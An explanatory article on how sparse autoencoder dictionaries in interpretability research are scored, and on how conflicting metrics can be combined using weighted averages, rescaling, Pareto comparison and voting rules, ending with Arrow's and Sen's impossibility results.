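# Combining conflicting interpretability metrics into a single ranking

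## Sparse dictionaries and the scores used to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, call that set a dictionary, and they use it because the raw internal state is hard to interpret. There are now many methods for training dictionaries. Researchers compare the results by how few directions a dictionary uses at a time, how accurately it reproduces the original state, how easily someone can describe the directions, and how useful they are in a practical task. These scores often rank dictionaries differently. Whether researchers can combine them into one defensible ranking depends partly on the scores and partly on the much older problem of turning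 several rankings into one.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual entries, called neurons, make poor units of explanation because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. If that is right, an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, with most of the weights at zero on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover both the directions and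 the weights.

It works in two steps. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most latents stay off. The decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the latents that came on:

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction, and the columns form the dictionary. There are usually far more columns than neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

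Training pushes the SAE to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, which penalizes every active latent. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The loss does not determine the right value of $\lambda$, so the same training method can produce many different dictionaries.

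As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every active latent towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced it with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest, so the designer chooses the number of active latents directly. Other groups changed the activation function, the network's structure or the loss. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) released *SAEBench*, which has become the standard public suite of SAE metrics, along with over 200 SAEs they trained using seven such recipes.

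### Why nobody can check a dictionary directly

All the recipes aim to find the "true features", the directions that the language model uses, but nobody has a list of them. Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this makes SAEs harder to benchmark than most machine learning systems, which can be tested against known answers.

Bricken and colleagues described a good decomposition as one in which people can interpret when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and in which the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They spent some time looking for a single quantity to use the way test loss is used elsewhere in machine learning, but found no satisfactory one. Researchers therefore rely on proxy metrics, measurable quantities that they hope will rise and fall with the correctness of the dictionary.

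In artificial data, unlike in a real model, the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic activations that mix 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on an average sample. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. These percentages may not carry over to a language model, because real features are correlated and these were independent,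 but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without learning the correct dictionary.

### Sparsity and fidelity

The oldest proxy is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. A dictionary with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 represents a typical token's activation vector as a sum of 80 directions. Researchers generally consider a lower L0 better because a shorter list of active latents is easier to read. L0 can range from 0 to the number of latents in the dictionary, but most work keeps it between 20 and 200. Designers more or less choose L0, through $k$ or $\lambda$, and the other scores change as a result.

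Fidelity scores measure how much the rewriting loses. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE) between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, where lower is better and 0 is perfect. Raw MSE has no upper limit, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a predictor that always outputs the average activation. A ratio of 1 means the rewriting is no better than that predictor. Explained variance, the score used in the experiment with 3,200 features, is 1 minus this ratio, so higher is better.

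MSE treats all errors of the same size alike, though the language model may care a great deal about some and not at all about others. Loss recovered gets at this by running the model on the reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss with the model's own activations, $H^*$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 2.5, 2.9 and 12, loss recovered is (2.9 − 12) / (2.5 − 12), or about 0.96. Higher is better. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction did not raise the loss, and 0 means that it raised the loss as much as using zeros.

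That zero point inflates scores, because wiping out a layer damages a language model so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction looks excellent by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% by this kind of measure. Yet GPT-4 running on the reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Most of the differences that matter between good dictionaries therefore fall within a narrow range near the top of the scale.

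Fidelity improves as L0 rises because each extra active latent gives the decoder one more direction for fitting the activation vector. Reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the dimension of that vector, so researchers usually compare fidelity only at matched L0. This comparison can still mislead. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector. It would have the best possible sparsity and fidelity but explain nothing.

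### Explanation

The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description of a latent predicts when the latent activates. In the version used by Karvonen and colleagues, a language model reads passages that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. One latent studied by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, was described roughly as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A language model acting as judge then receives only the description and 14 new passages in shuffled order, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents.

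Higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 1, but the score a judge gets by always answering "no" depends on the mix of passages. Of the 14 passages, ten are random and four come from the latent's activating examples. If none of the random ten activates the latent, always answering "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per latent, so the same strategy would score 0.50. The two tests share a name, but a score of 0.75 is barely above this baseline on the first and well above it on the second.

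Dictionaries with lower L0 are often easier to explain, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also found that dictionaries with many latents and few active ones were the easiest to explain, using a method that needs less compute and explains latents by short token sequences. This is probably partly because a sparser dictionary suppresses weak activations, which tend not to fit a simple description. But Gao and colleagues found that a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active was also easy to explain, since many of its latents were on nearly all the time.

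### Downstream tasks

Downstream scores measure how useful the dictionary is for a task. The most common is sparse probing, which tests whether one latent or a handful captures a concept that people already have a name for. To test for the sentiment of a product review, for example, the tester finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews, trains a simple linear classifier (a probe) on those latents alone, and measures its accuracy on new reviews. Karvonen and colleagues do this for 35 yes-or-no tasks and concentrate on $k = 1$. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, and the maximum is 1. A more demanding baseline is the accuracy of the same procedure on raw entries of the activation vector, which was 0.65 for the layer of Gemma-2-2B (a small open model from Google) that they used.

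Probing accuracy tends to rise with L0 and then fall. At very low L0, the pressure to switch on few latents leads to feature absorption. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may stay off for the word "short" because the latent for "short" already implies the letter. No single latent then tracks the concept. At very high L0, the latents become dense, and each one is on for too many unrelated inputs to represent a specific concept.

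A second kind of test edits the model. RAVEL, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues adapted for SAEs, tests whether an edit can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while preserving its knowledge that Parisians speak French. The tester encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the altered latents and lets the model continue. The score averages "cause", which measures whether the country changed, and "isolation", which measures whether everything else stayed the same. It is therefore already a small composite index, and its equal weights are a choice. The maximum is 1, though a supervised method built for the purpose reached only 0.87. An edit that changed nothing would pass on isolation and fail on cause, so the practical floor is near 0.5. RAVEL scores generally improve with L0. Karvonen and colleagues suspect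 that extreme sparsity forces each active latent to represent several concepts, so that copying one concept copies others too.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier with a bad habit. The tester trains it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learns gender along with profession. The tester then zeroes a few latents, those most closely tied to gender, and checks the classifier on a balanced set:

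$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the intervention, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these were 0.65, 0.71 and 0.95, the score would be 0.2. Higher is better; 0 means removing the latents did not help, 1 means it raised accuracy to the oracle's level, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy. Moderate L0 sometimes scores best, perhaps for the same two reasons as in probing. After auditing the suite, Chanin advises against using SCR at all.

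### From several scores to one order

Put side by side, the scales have little in common.

| Score | Better | Value with no skill | Top | As L0 rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | lower | none (the designer sets it) | no agreed best value | – |
| Normalised MSE | lower | 1 | 0 | improves |
| Loss recovered | higher | 0 | 1 | improves |
| Automated interpretability | higher | 0.71 or 0.50, by test set | 1 | often worsens |
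| Sparse probing | higher | 0.50 | 1 | improves, then worsens |
| RAVEL | higher | about 0.5 | 1 | improves |
| SCR | higher | 0 | 1 | sometimes best in the middle |

A ranking is a complete and consistent order. Complete means that for any two dictionaries, either one ranks above the other or they tie. Consistent means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Any single score produces a ranking because numbers are ordered. Seven scores produce seven rankings, and the last column shows how easily these can conflict. If the same recipe is used to train one dictionary to an L0 of 40 and another to an L0 of 320, the sparser dictionary will probably score better on interpretability, while the denser one scores better on loss recovered and RAVEL.

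People still want a single ranking of dictionaries. Users have to choose a dictionary, and anyone who proposes a new recipe wants to claim that it beats the old ones. Chanin describes how the field advances through small comparisons of this sort, with later work building on whichever variant won, so a ranking takes hold whether or not anyone has defended it. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to provide one. They write that their metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score" because users want different things, the scales and noise levels differ, and any weights would be arbitrary. *SAEBench*, the 2024 post by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues that announced the beta version of the suite, had already argued that the best SAE varies with the task.

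That objection applies most strongly to weighted sums, and there are ways to compare dictionaries without adding their scores. A composite index rescales and weights the metrics, then ranks the dictionaries by their sum. A Pareto comparison places one dictionary above another only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and leaves every other pair unordered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared a new type of SAE with a baseline using Pareto frontiers, the sets of dictionaries that no other dictionary beats in this sense. A voting method ignores the sizes of the scores and uses a fixed rule to combine each metric's ranking of the dictionaries into one.

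## One small example ranked by an average, a Pareto comparison and a vote

Suppose a lab has trained three dictionaries, A, B and C, with the same L0, so that sparsity gives no reason to prefer any of them. The lab scores each one on fidelity (loss recovered), explanation (an automated interpretability score, on a test where guessing earns 0.50) and downstream performance (sparse probing accuracy). Higher is better on all three. This is an invented example with invented scores:

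| Dictionary | Fidelity | Explanation | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.745 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A has the best fidelity, B the best explanation score and C the best downstream score. An example like this shows that a ranking method can produce a certain result, but not how often that result occurs with real dictionaries. These scores are also deliberately hard to rank.

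### Averages, raw and rescaled

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S(X) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(X)$$

Here $s_i(X)$ is the score of dictionary $X$ on metric $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are positive and sum to 1. With equal weights, B averages 0.840, C 0.827 and A 0.808, so the ranking is B, C, A.

The explanation scores almost entirely determine this ranking. B leads A by 0.15 on explanation and trails by only 0.01 on fidelity and 0.045 downstream. The explanation scores span 0.15 from worst to best, while the other two metrics span 0.05 each, so equal weights on the raw scores give explanation the most influence. *Vote'n'Rank*, a framework by Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) for ranking machine learning systems with voting rules, starts from the objection that a plain mean treats all the metrics as the same kind. Rofin and colleagues also ask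 whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another, which a weighted average always allows.

The usual answer to the first complaint is to put the metrics on a common scale before adding them. Min-max rescaling, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes as a commonly adopted method, subtracts the lowest score on a metric and divides by the range:

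$$s'(X) = \frac{s(X) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The best dictionary on each metric now scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Dictionary | Fidelity | Explanation | Downstream | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

The ranking is now A, B, C. A has gone from last to first although none of the lab's measurements changed.

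Rescaling changed the weights, even though nobody set them. Subtracting the minimum doesn't affect the order, because it takes the same amount off every dictionary, but dividing by the range does, because it multiplies each metric's raw scores by a weight. Fidelity and downstream each have a range of 0.05, so a raw point on either is worth 20 rescaled points. Explanation has a range of 0.15, so a raw point there is worth 6.67. As shares of the total, the weights are 43% for fidelity, 14% for explanation and 43% for downstream. The European Commission's guide treats rescaling and weighting as separate steps, but dividing by the range and then adding the results equally also weights the raw scores.

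A lab that wanted a particular winner could also choose the weights openly. These three sets, applied to the raw scores, put each dictionary first in turn:

| Weights (fidelity, explanation, downstream) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.845 | A, B, C |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.842 | B, C, A |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.778 | C, A, B |

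None of these is absurd. Someone who wants a dictionary for building classifiers could defend the third, and someone who wants to read the latents could defend the second. A small change in the weights can also change which dictionary comes first. If fidelity and downstream get equal weights, A comes first only when explanation gets less than about 15.5% of the total weight, and min-max rescaling happened to give explanation 14.3%.

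### A Pareto comparison

In a Pareto comparison, one dictionary dominates another, and so ranks above it, only if it scores no worse on any metric. A beats B on fidelity and downstream but loses on explanation. B beats C on fidelity and explanation but loses on downstream. C beats A on explanation and downstream but loses on fidelity. No dictionary dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier and the comparison does not rank them.

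When dominance holds, it is the safest verdict, because every weighted average with positive weights agrees with it. But a dictionary can be on the frontier without being the best choice under any weights. For example, a dictionary M with scores of 0.935, 0.71 and 0.701 would narrowly beat C on fidelity, A on explanation and B downstream, so none of them would dominate it. The average scores of A, B and C are 0.960, 0.783 and 0.732, which are higher than M's on every metric. Whatever the weights, at least one of the three must score at least as well as their average, and so better than M. A place on the frontier is therefore a weak recommendation, especially when there are many metrics, because a dictionary then has more chances to come out slightly ahead on one of them.

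### Votes

In a vote, each metric acts as a voter and submits its ranking of the dictionaries:

- Fidelity: A, B, C
- Explanation: B, C, A
- Downstream: C, A, B

With $n$ candidates, the Borda count gives $n - 1$ points for first place in a ranking, $n - 2$ for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Each of the three dictionaries has one first place, one second and one third, so each gets $2 + 1 + 0 = 3$ points, and they all tie.

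Pairwise majority compares two dictionaries at a time and ranks one above the other if it scores higher on more metrics. A beats B on fidelity and downstream, and B beats C on fidelity and explanation, so a consistent ranking would put A above C. But C beats A on explanation and downstream. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who found in the 18th century that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates it with the same three ballots. Whichever dictionary is called the best, another one scores higher on two of the three metrics.

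The pattern also occurs in real scores. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated metrics as voters on a benchmark of language models. On its formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On length, where shorter is better, GPT-3.5 came first, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. Majorities of the metrics therefore ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

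Kemeny's rule always returns at least one ranking, even from a cycle. For every possible ranking of the dictionaries, it counts the pairs that each metric puts in the opposite order, adds these disagreements up over all the metrics, and selects the ranking with the fewest. The ranking A, B, C agrees completely with fidelity. It disagrees with explanation on two pairs, because explanation puts both B and C above A, and with downstream on two pairs, because downstream puts C above both A and B, for a total of 4. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also have 4 disagreements each, while the remaining three (A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A) have 5. Kemeny's rule therefore eliminates half of the possible rankings, but the three that remain are tied and each has a different dictionary in first place.

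Checking every ranking is easy with three dictionaries, which have six possible orders, but ten dictionaries have 3,628,800. There are shortcuts, but no known method stays fast as the number of dictionaries grows, which is why Rofin and colleagues left Kemeny's rule out of their framework.

All three voting rules fail to pick a winner because the rankings are symmetric. If the lab renamed A as B, B as C, and C as A, the metrics would still produce the same three rankings, but each ranking would come from a different metric. A rule that uses only the rankings, and treats all metrics alike and all dictionaries alike, therefore cannot distinguish A, B and C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Donald Saari holds that ballots in this pattern cancel each other out, so a tie is the natural result. The lab can break the tie by giving some metrics more votes than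 others, but the winner then depends on the weights. Rofin and colleagues show how to find weights that make a chosen system beat every other by majority, or establish that none exist. In this example, A wins if fidelity has more than half of the votes, B wins if explanation does, and C wins if downstream does.

A vote ignores the size of each difference, so C's downstream lead of 0.005 over A counts as much as B's lead of 0.15 over A on explanation. Suppose the lab repeats the downstream test and A and C swap scores, so that A gets 0.75 and C gets 0.745. The downstream ranking becomes A, C, B. A now beats both B and C by two metrics to one, the cycle disappears, and the Borda count gives A 4 points, B 3 and C 2. A change that could easily be measurement noise has turned a three-way tie into a clear ranking. The raw average still ranks them B, C, A, and the rescaled average still ranks them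 A, B, C.

### Adding a dictionary nobody would choose

Now the lab trains a fourth dictionary, D, which scores 0.90 on fidelity, 0.75 on explanation and 0.65 downstream. B and C both dominate it, so nobody with access to either has a reason to use D. The scores of A, B and C stay exactly as they were. (The cycle is back too, because the repeated downstream test was only a supposition.)

| Rule | A, B and C alone | After D joins |
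|---|---|---|
| Raw average | B, C, A | B, C, A, D |
| Min-max sum | A, B, C | B, C, A, D |
| Pareto comparison | no pair ordered | D below B and below C, no other pair ordered |
| Borda count | three-way tie | B and C tie, then A, then D |
| Pairwise majority | cycle | same cycle, with D below all three |
| Kemeny's rule | three tied rankings | the same three, each with D last |

Under min-max rescaling, the sums become 2.38 for B, 2.04 for C, 1.95 for A and 0.33 for D. A drops from first to last among the original three.

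A falls behind B because D's low scores widen the ranges used to rescale fidelity and downstream scores, so differences on those two metrics count for less. D has the lowest fidelity, which widens that range from 0.05 to 0.08, and the lowest downstream score, which doubles that range. A raw point is now worth 12.5 rescaled points on fidelity and 10 on downstream, instead of 20 on each. D's explanation score falls between A's and C's, so that range stays the same and a raw point is still worth 6.67. Before D was added, A's leads over B on fidelity and downstream were worth 0.20 and 0.90, a total of 1.10, against a deficit of 1.00 on explanation. With D included, the same leads are worth 0.125 and 0.45, a total of 0.575, against the same deficit.

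The ranking also depends on how bad D is. If D's fidelity were 0.50 instead of 0.90, the fidelity range would be 0.48, and the rescaled gaps between A, B and C on that metric would almost vanish. The sums would then be 2.56 for C, 2.48 for B and 1.95 for A. So the lab can put A first by leaving D out, B first by including D, or C first by including a worse version of D. The European Commission's guide suggests replacing outliers with the next-lowest score, which might correct for a fidelity of 0.50 but would not apply to one of 0.90.

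The Borda count has a different problem, which is that its totals depend on how many similar dictionaries are included. A dictionary's points on a metric equal the number of dictionaries it beats. A, B and C all beat D on fidelity and downstream, so each gains 2 points. Only B and C beat D on explanation, so they gain a third. The totals are A 5, B 6, C 6 and D 1. Every further dictionary like D would put A another point behind B and C, and with ten of them the totals would be 23, 33 and 33. Someone could therefore get B ranked above A by training and submitting a batch of mediocre variants. This could also happen without any intention of cheating, since researchers routinely train the same recipe at many settings. Min-max rescaling is less sensitive to the number of similar dictionaries, because ten copies of D stretch the ranges no further than one does.

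Both methods violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the order of two items depends only on how the voters compare those two. The order can change even when no new item is added. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters rank four candidates, A, B, C and X, and all put X last. The Borda scores are A 15, B 14 and C 13. Four voters then move X up past one or two of the others, without changing how they order A, B and C. The scores become C 13, B 12 and A 11, which reverses the ranking of the three. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (Wang and Luo, 2009) shows with numerical examples that adding or deleting an option can also reverse rankings under several other decision methods.

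Under the raw average, the Pareto comparison and pairwise majority, a third dictionary cannot change how two others compare, because each method uses only the scores of those two. Kemeny's rule does not have this property in general, although adding D does not change the order of the other dictionaries here. However, the raw average depends on the units of the metrics, the Pareto comparison leaves most pairs unordered, and pairwise majority can produce a cycle. Arrow's theorem generalizes this dilemma to every rule that uses only rankings.

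A real leaderboard can behave like the invented one. Gordienko and colleagues ranked fifteen language models on high school world history questions by averaging their ranks on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Claude-3-Opus came third. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen, Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's rank on time but not GPT-3.5's, just as D lowers A's rank on explanation. They searched the benchmark and found such flips in 44 of its 57 subjects and cycles in 51.

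Fixing the ends of each scale in advance keeps the rescaling but stops new entries from changing it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) did this in 1994 for the Human Development Index, which it uses to compare countries. Its *Human Development Report 1994* set the scale for life expectancy, for example, at 25 to 85 years. UNDP explains that each country's score on a dimension is then its position between the two ends, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Other countries' results therefore don't affect the score.

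The lab could do the same, with 0 and 1 as the ends for fidelity, and 0.50 (guessing) and 1 for the other two metrics. The sums are then 2.07 for B, 2.03 for C, 1.87 for A and 1.70 for D, and adding more dictionaries would not change them. But the choice of ends also affects how much weight each metric gets. Most good dictionaries have a loss recovered close to 1, so the lab could reasonably start the fidelity scale at 0.90 instead of 0, which makes every difference in fidelity count ten times as much. The sums become 1.80 for B, 1.69 for A, 1.40 for C and 0.80 for D. B still ranks first, but A is now ahead of C.

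## Theorems on turning several metrics into one ranking

In the example with dictionaries A, B, C and D, adding D changed the Borda count's order, and pairwise majority produced a cycle. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid both faults if it uses only rankings and also meets three other mild conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers such as Condorcet and Borda studied the properties of particular voting procedures, whereas Arrow started from the properties and looked for procedures that have them.

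Arrow wrote about people ranking social policies, but his proof doesn't depend on who or what does the ranking. Other researchers have applied his theorem to engineering design and to the choice between scientific theories, with criteria in place of people. Here each metric is a voter and each dictionary is a candidate. The theorem applies when there are at least three dictionaries and two metrics.

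### Arrow's five conditions

Universal domain means that the rule returns a result for every combination of rankings the metrics could produce. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three dictionaries, so a rule that combines three metrics must handle 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Requiring this for interpretability scores amounts to assuming nothing in advance about how the scores relate.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to universal domain in the case of moral values, because a value, unlike a person, can rank given options only one way. This is partly true of metrics too, since a fixed dictionary has only one loss recovered on a fixed test set. But people choose a benchmark's rule before most of the dictionaries it will rank exist, and repeating a measurement can give a different result. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task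 Benchmarks*, accordingly require a benchmark's rule to work for any list of three or more models. Gordienko and colleagues still consider universal domain unreasonable for benchmarks, because known trade-offs between metrics rule out some combinations in advance.

Social ordering means the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. Without it, a user's choice can depend on the order in which they compare dictionaries. In the cycle from the example, comparing A with B and then the winner with C leads to C, while starting with B and C leads to A.

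Weak Pareto means that if every metric ranks one dictionary strictly above another, the final ranking does too. This condition is only as sensible as the list of metrics. A lab that scored dictionaries only on sparsity and fidelity would have to give first place to the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe, even though it explains nothing.

Non-dictatorship means that no metric is a dictator. A metric is a dictator if, whenever it ranks one dictionary strictly above another, the final ranking does too, regardless of the other metrics. A lab can create a dictator unintentionally. Suppose it ranks dictionaries by pairwise majority on three metrics: normalized MSE, explained variance and an explanation score. Explained variance is 1 minus normalized MSE, so these two fidelity metrics always agree, and they outvote the explanation score whenever it disagrees. Normalized MSE is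 then a dictator in Arrow's sense. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes weights that correct for this kind of redundancy among a benchmark's tasks, though they require a suitable measure of how far apart two tasks are.

The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that the order of A and B depend only on how the metrics rank those two. The Borda count violated it when D joined. On a leaderboard, IIA would stop a lab from changing the order of A and B by retraining C. Arrow stated the condition for a fixed set of candidates whose rankings might change. Zhang and Hardt state it for lists with different members, so it also covers adding a new model.

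### Why the conditions conflict

By Arrow's theorem, any rule with universal domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator. Zhang and Hardt give a proof for benchmarks that uses decisive groups. A group of metrics is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one dictionary above another, the final ranking does too, regardless of the other metrics. By weak Pareto, the group of all the metrics is decisive. The proof then shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive metric, which is the dictator.

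The first step of the proof is to show that if a group of metrics can override all the others on one pair of dictionaries, it can override them on every pair. Suppose fidelity can do this for A over B, meaning that the final ranking puts A above B whenever fidelity does, even if all the other metrics put B above A. Now suppose fidelity ranks A first, B second, and C third, while every other metric puts B above both A and C.

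- The final ranking puts A above B, by assumption.
- It puts B above C, by weak Pareto, because every metric does.
- It therefore puts A above C, by social ordering.

In this case, the other metrics may order A and C either way. By IIA, the final order of A and C depends only on how the metrics rank those two. So the final ranking puts A above C whenever fidelity does. Similar cases extend the result to all other pairs.

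To see how a group shrinks, suppose that fidelity and downstream performance are decisive together, and take the rankings from the example. Fidelity ranks the dictionaries A, B, C; explanation ranks them B, C, A; and downstream ranks them C, A, B. Universal domain obliges the rule to accept this pattern. Fidelity and downstream both put A above B, so the final ranking does too. That leaves two possibilities for C:

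- If C is below A, the final ranking agrees with fidelity about A and C, against both of the other metrics. By the preliminary result, fidelity is decisive alone.
- If C is level with A or above it, then C is also above B. Only downstream ranks C above B, so downstream is decisive alone.

Either way, one metric is a dictator. With more metrics, the same argument applies to groups of metrics, and repeating it eventually leaves a group with only one metric.

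### Which condition each rule breaks

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Borda count | IIA |
| Pairwise majority | social ordering |
| Kemeny's rule | IIA |
| Ranking by fidelity alone | non-dictatorship |
| Pareto comparison | social ordering |

The example showed the faults of the Borda count and pairwise majority. Ranking by fidelity alone satisfies everything else on the list. It always gives a ranking, it preserves any order that all the metrics share, and the order of two dictionaries never depends on a third.

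Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the metrics, fails less obviously. On the cyclic rankings above, it ties three orders (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), so the lab needs a tie-break. Suppose the tie-break selects A, B, C, which puts A above C although two of the three metrics favor C. The lab then retrains B badly, so that B comes last on every metric, while each metric's order of A and C stays the same. Kemeny's rule now returns C, A, B, so A and C have swapped places only because B got worse. The same problem arises if the lab chooses either of the other tied orders, though with a different pair, or if it declares a three-way tie.

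A Pareto comparison violates social ordering because it leaves some pairs unordered. Counting those pairs as ties doesn't produce a ranking either, because A would tie with both B and D even though B dominates D. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions if its ties are allowed to be inconsistent in this way. Allan Gibbard then showed that all such rules are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, a certain group of metrics decides the order of a pair whenever all its members agree, and if any member puts one item above another, the rule can't reverse that order. The Pareto comparison is the extreme case, in which the group includes every metric.

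In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared three algorithms for training neural networks on eight test problems, by speed and final performance. They left any two algorithms unordered when the criteria conflicted. This gave one partial order per problem, and they looked for the most and least typical of the eight instead of merging them. The least typical came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat the two designed to improve on it. A lab could likewise report one partial order of dictionaries for each language model or layer, but would still have to choose between the unordered dictionaries.

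### Using the sizes of the scores

Arrow deliberately limited his rules to rankings. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so information about the strength of preferences would be useless. This limit seems out of place for dictionaries, since anyone can compute a score such as loss recovered. In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework to let each voter give every candidate a number. How a rule can use these numbers depends on which of their features are meaningful. If a score's unit or zero point is arbitrary, changing it shouldn't change the final ranking.

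Suppose that every metric has its own arbitrary zero and its own arbitrary unit. The ranking must then stay the same when someone replaces each score $s_i$ on metric $i$ with

$$a_i + b_i s_i, \qquad b_i > 0$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ can differ from metric to metric. Sen showed that the impossibility remains in this case. To see why, take A and B, with fidelity scores of 0.98 and 0.97. Multiplying all fidelity scores by 48 and subtracting 46.06 turns these two into 0.98 and 0.50. If both versions have to give the same result, the size of the gap can't matter. The rule could still judge the gap by comparing it with the scores of other dictionaries, but IIA forbids that. Only the order of the two scores is left, and Arrow's theorem applies again. Min-max rescaling does compare the gap with other dictionaries' scores, and for that reason the order of A, B and C changed when D joined.

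A metric with a real zero carries more information. Changing the unit then multiplies every score by $b_i$ without shifting it, so the ratio between two dictionaries' scores stays the same. This allows a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$G(X) = \prod_i s_i(X)^{w_i}$$

Comparing two dictionaries gives

$$\frac{G(A)}{G(B)} = \prod_i \left(\frac{s_i(A)}{s_i(B)}\right)^{w_i}$$

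The units cancel, so reporting accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction makes no difference. No third dictionary appears in the formula, so the rule also satisfies IIA.

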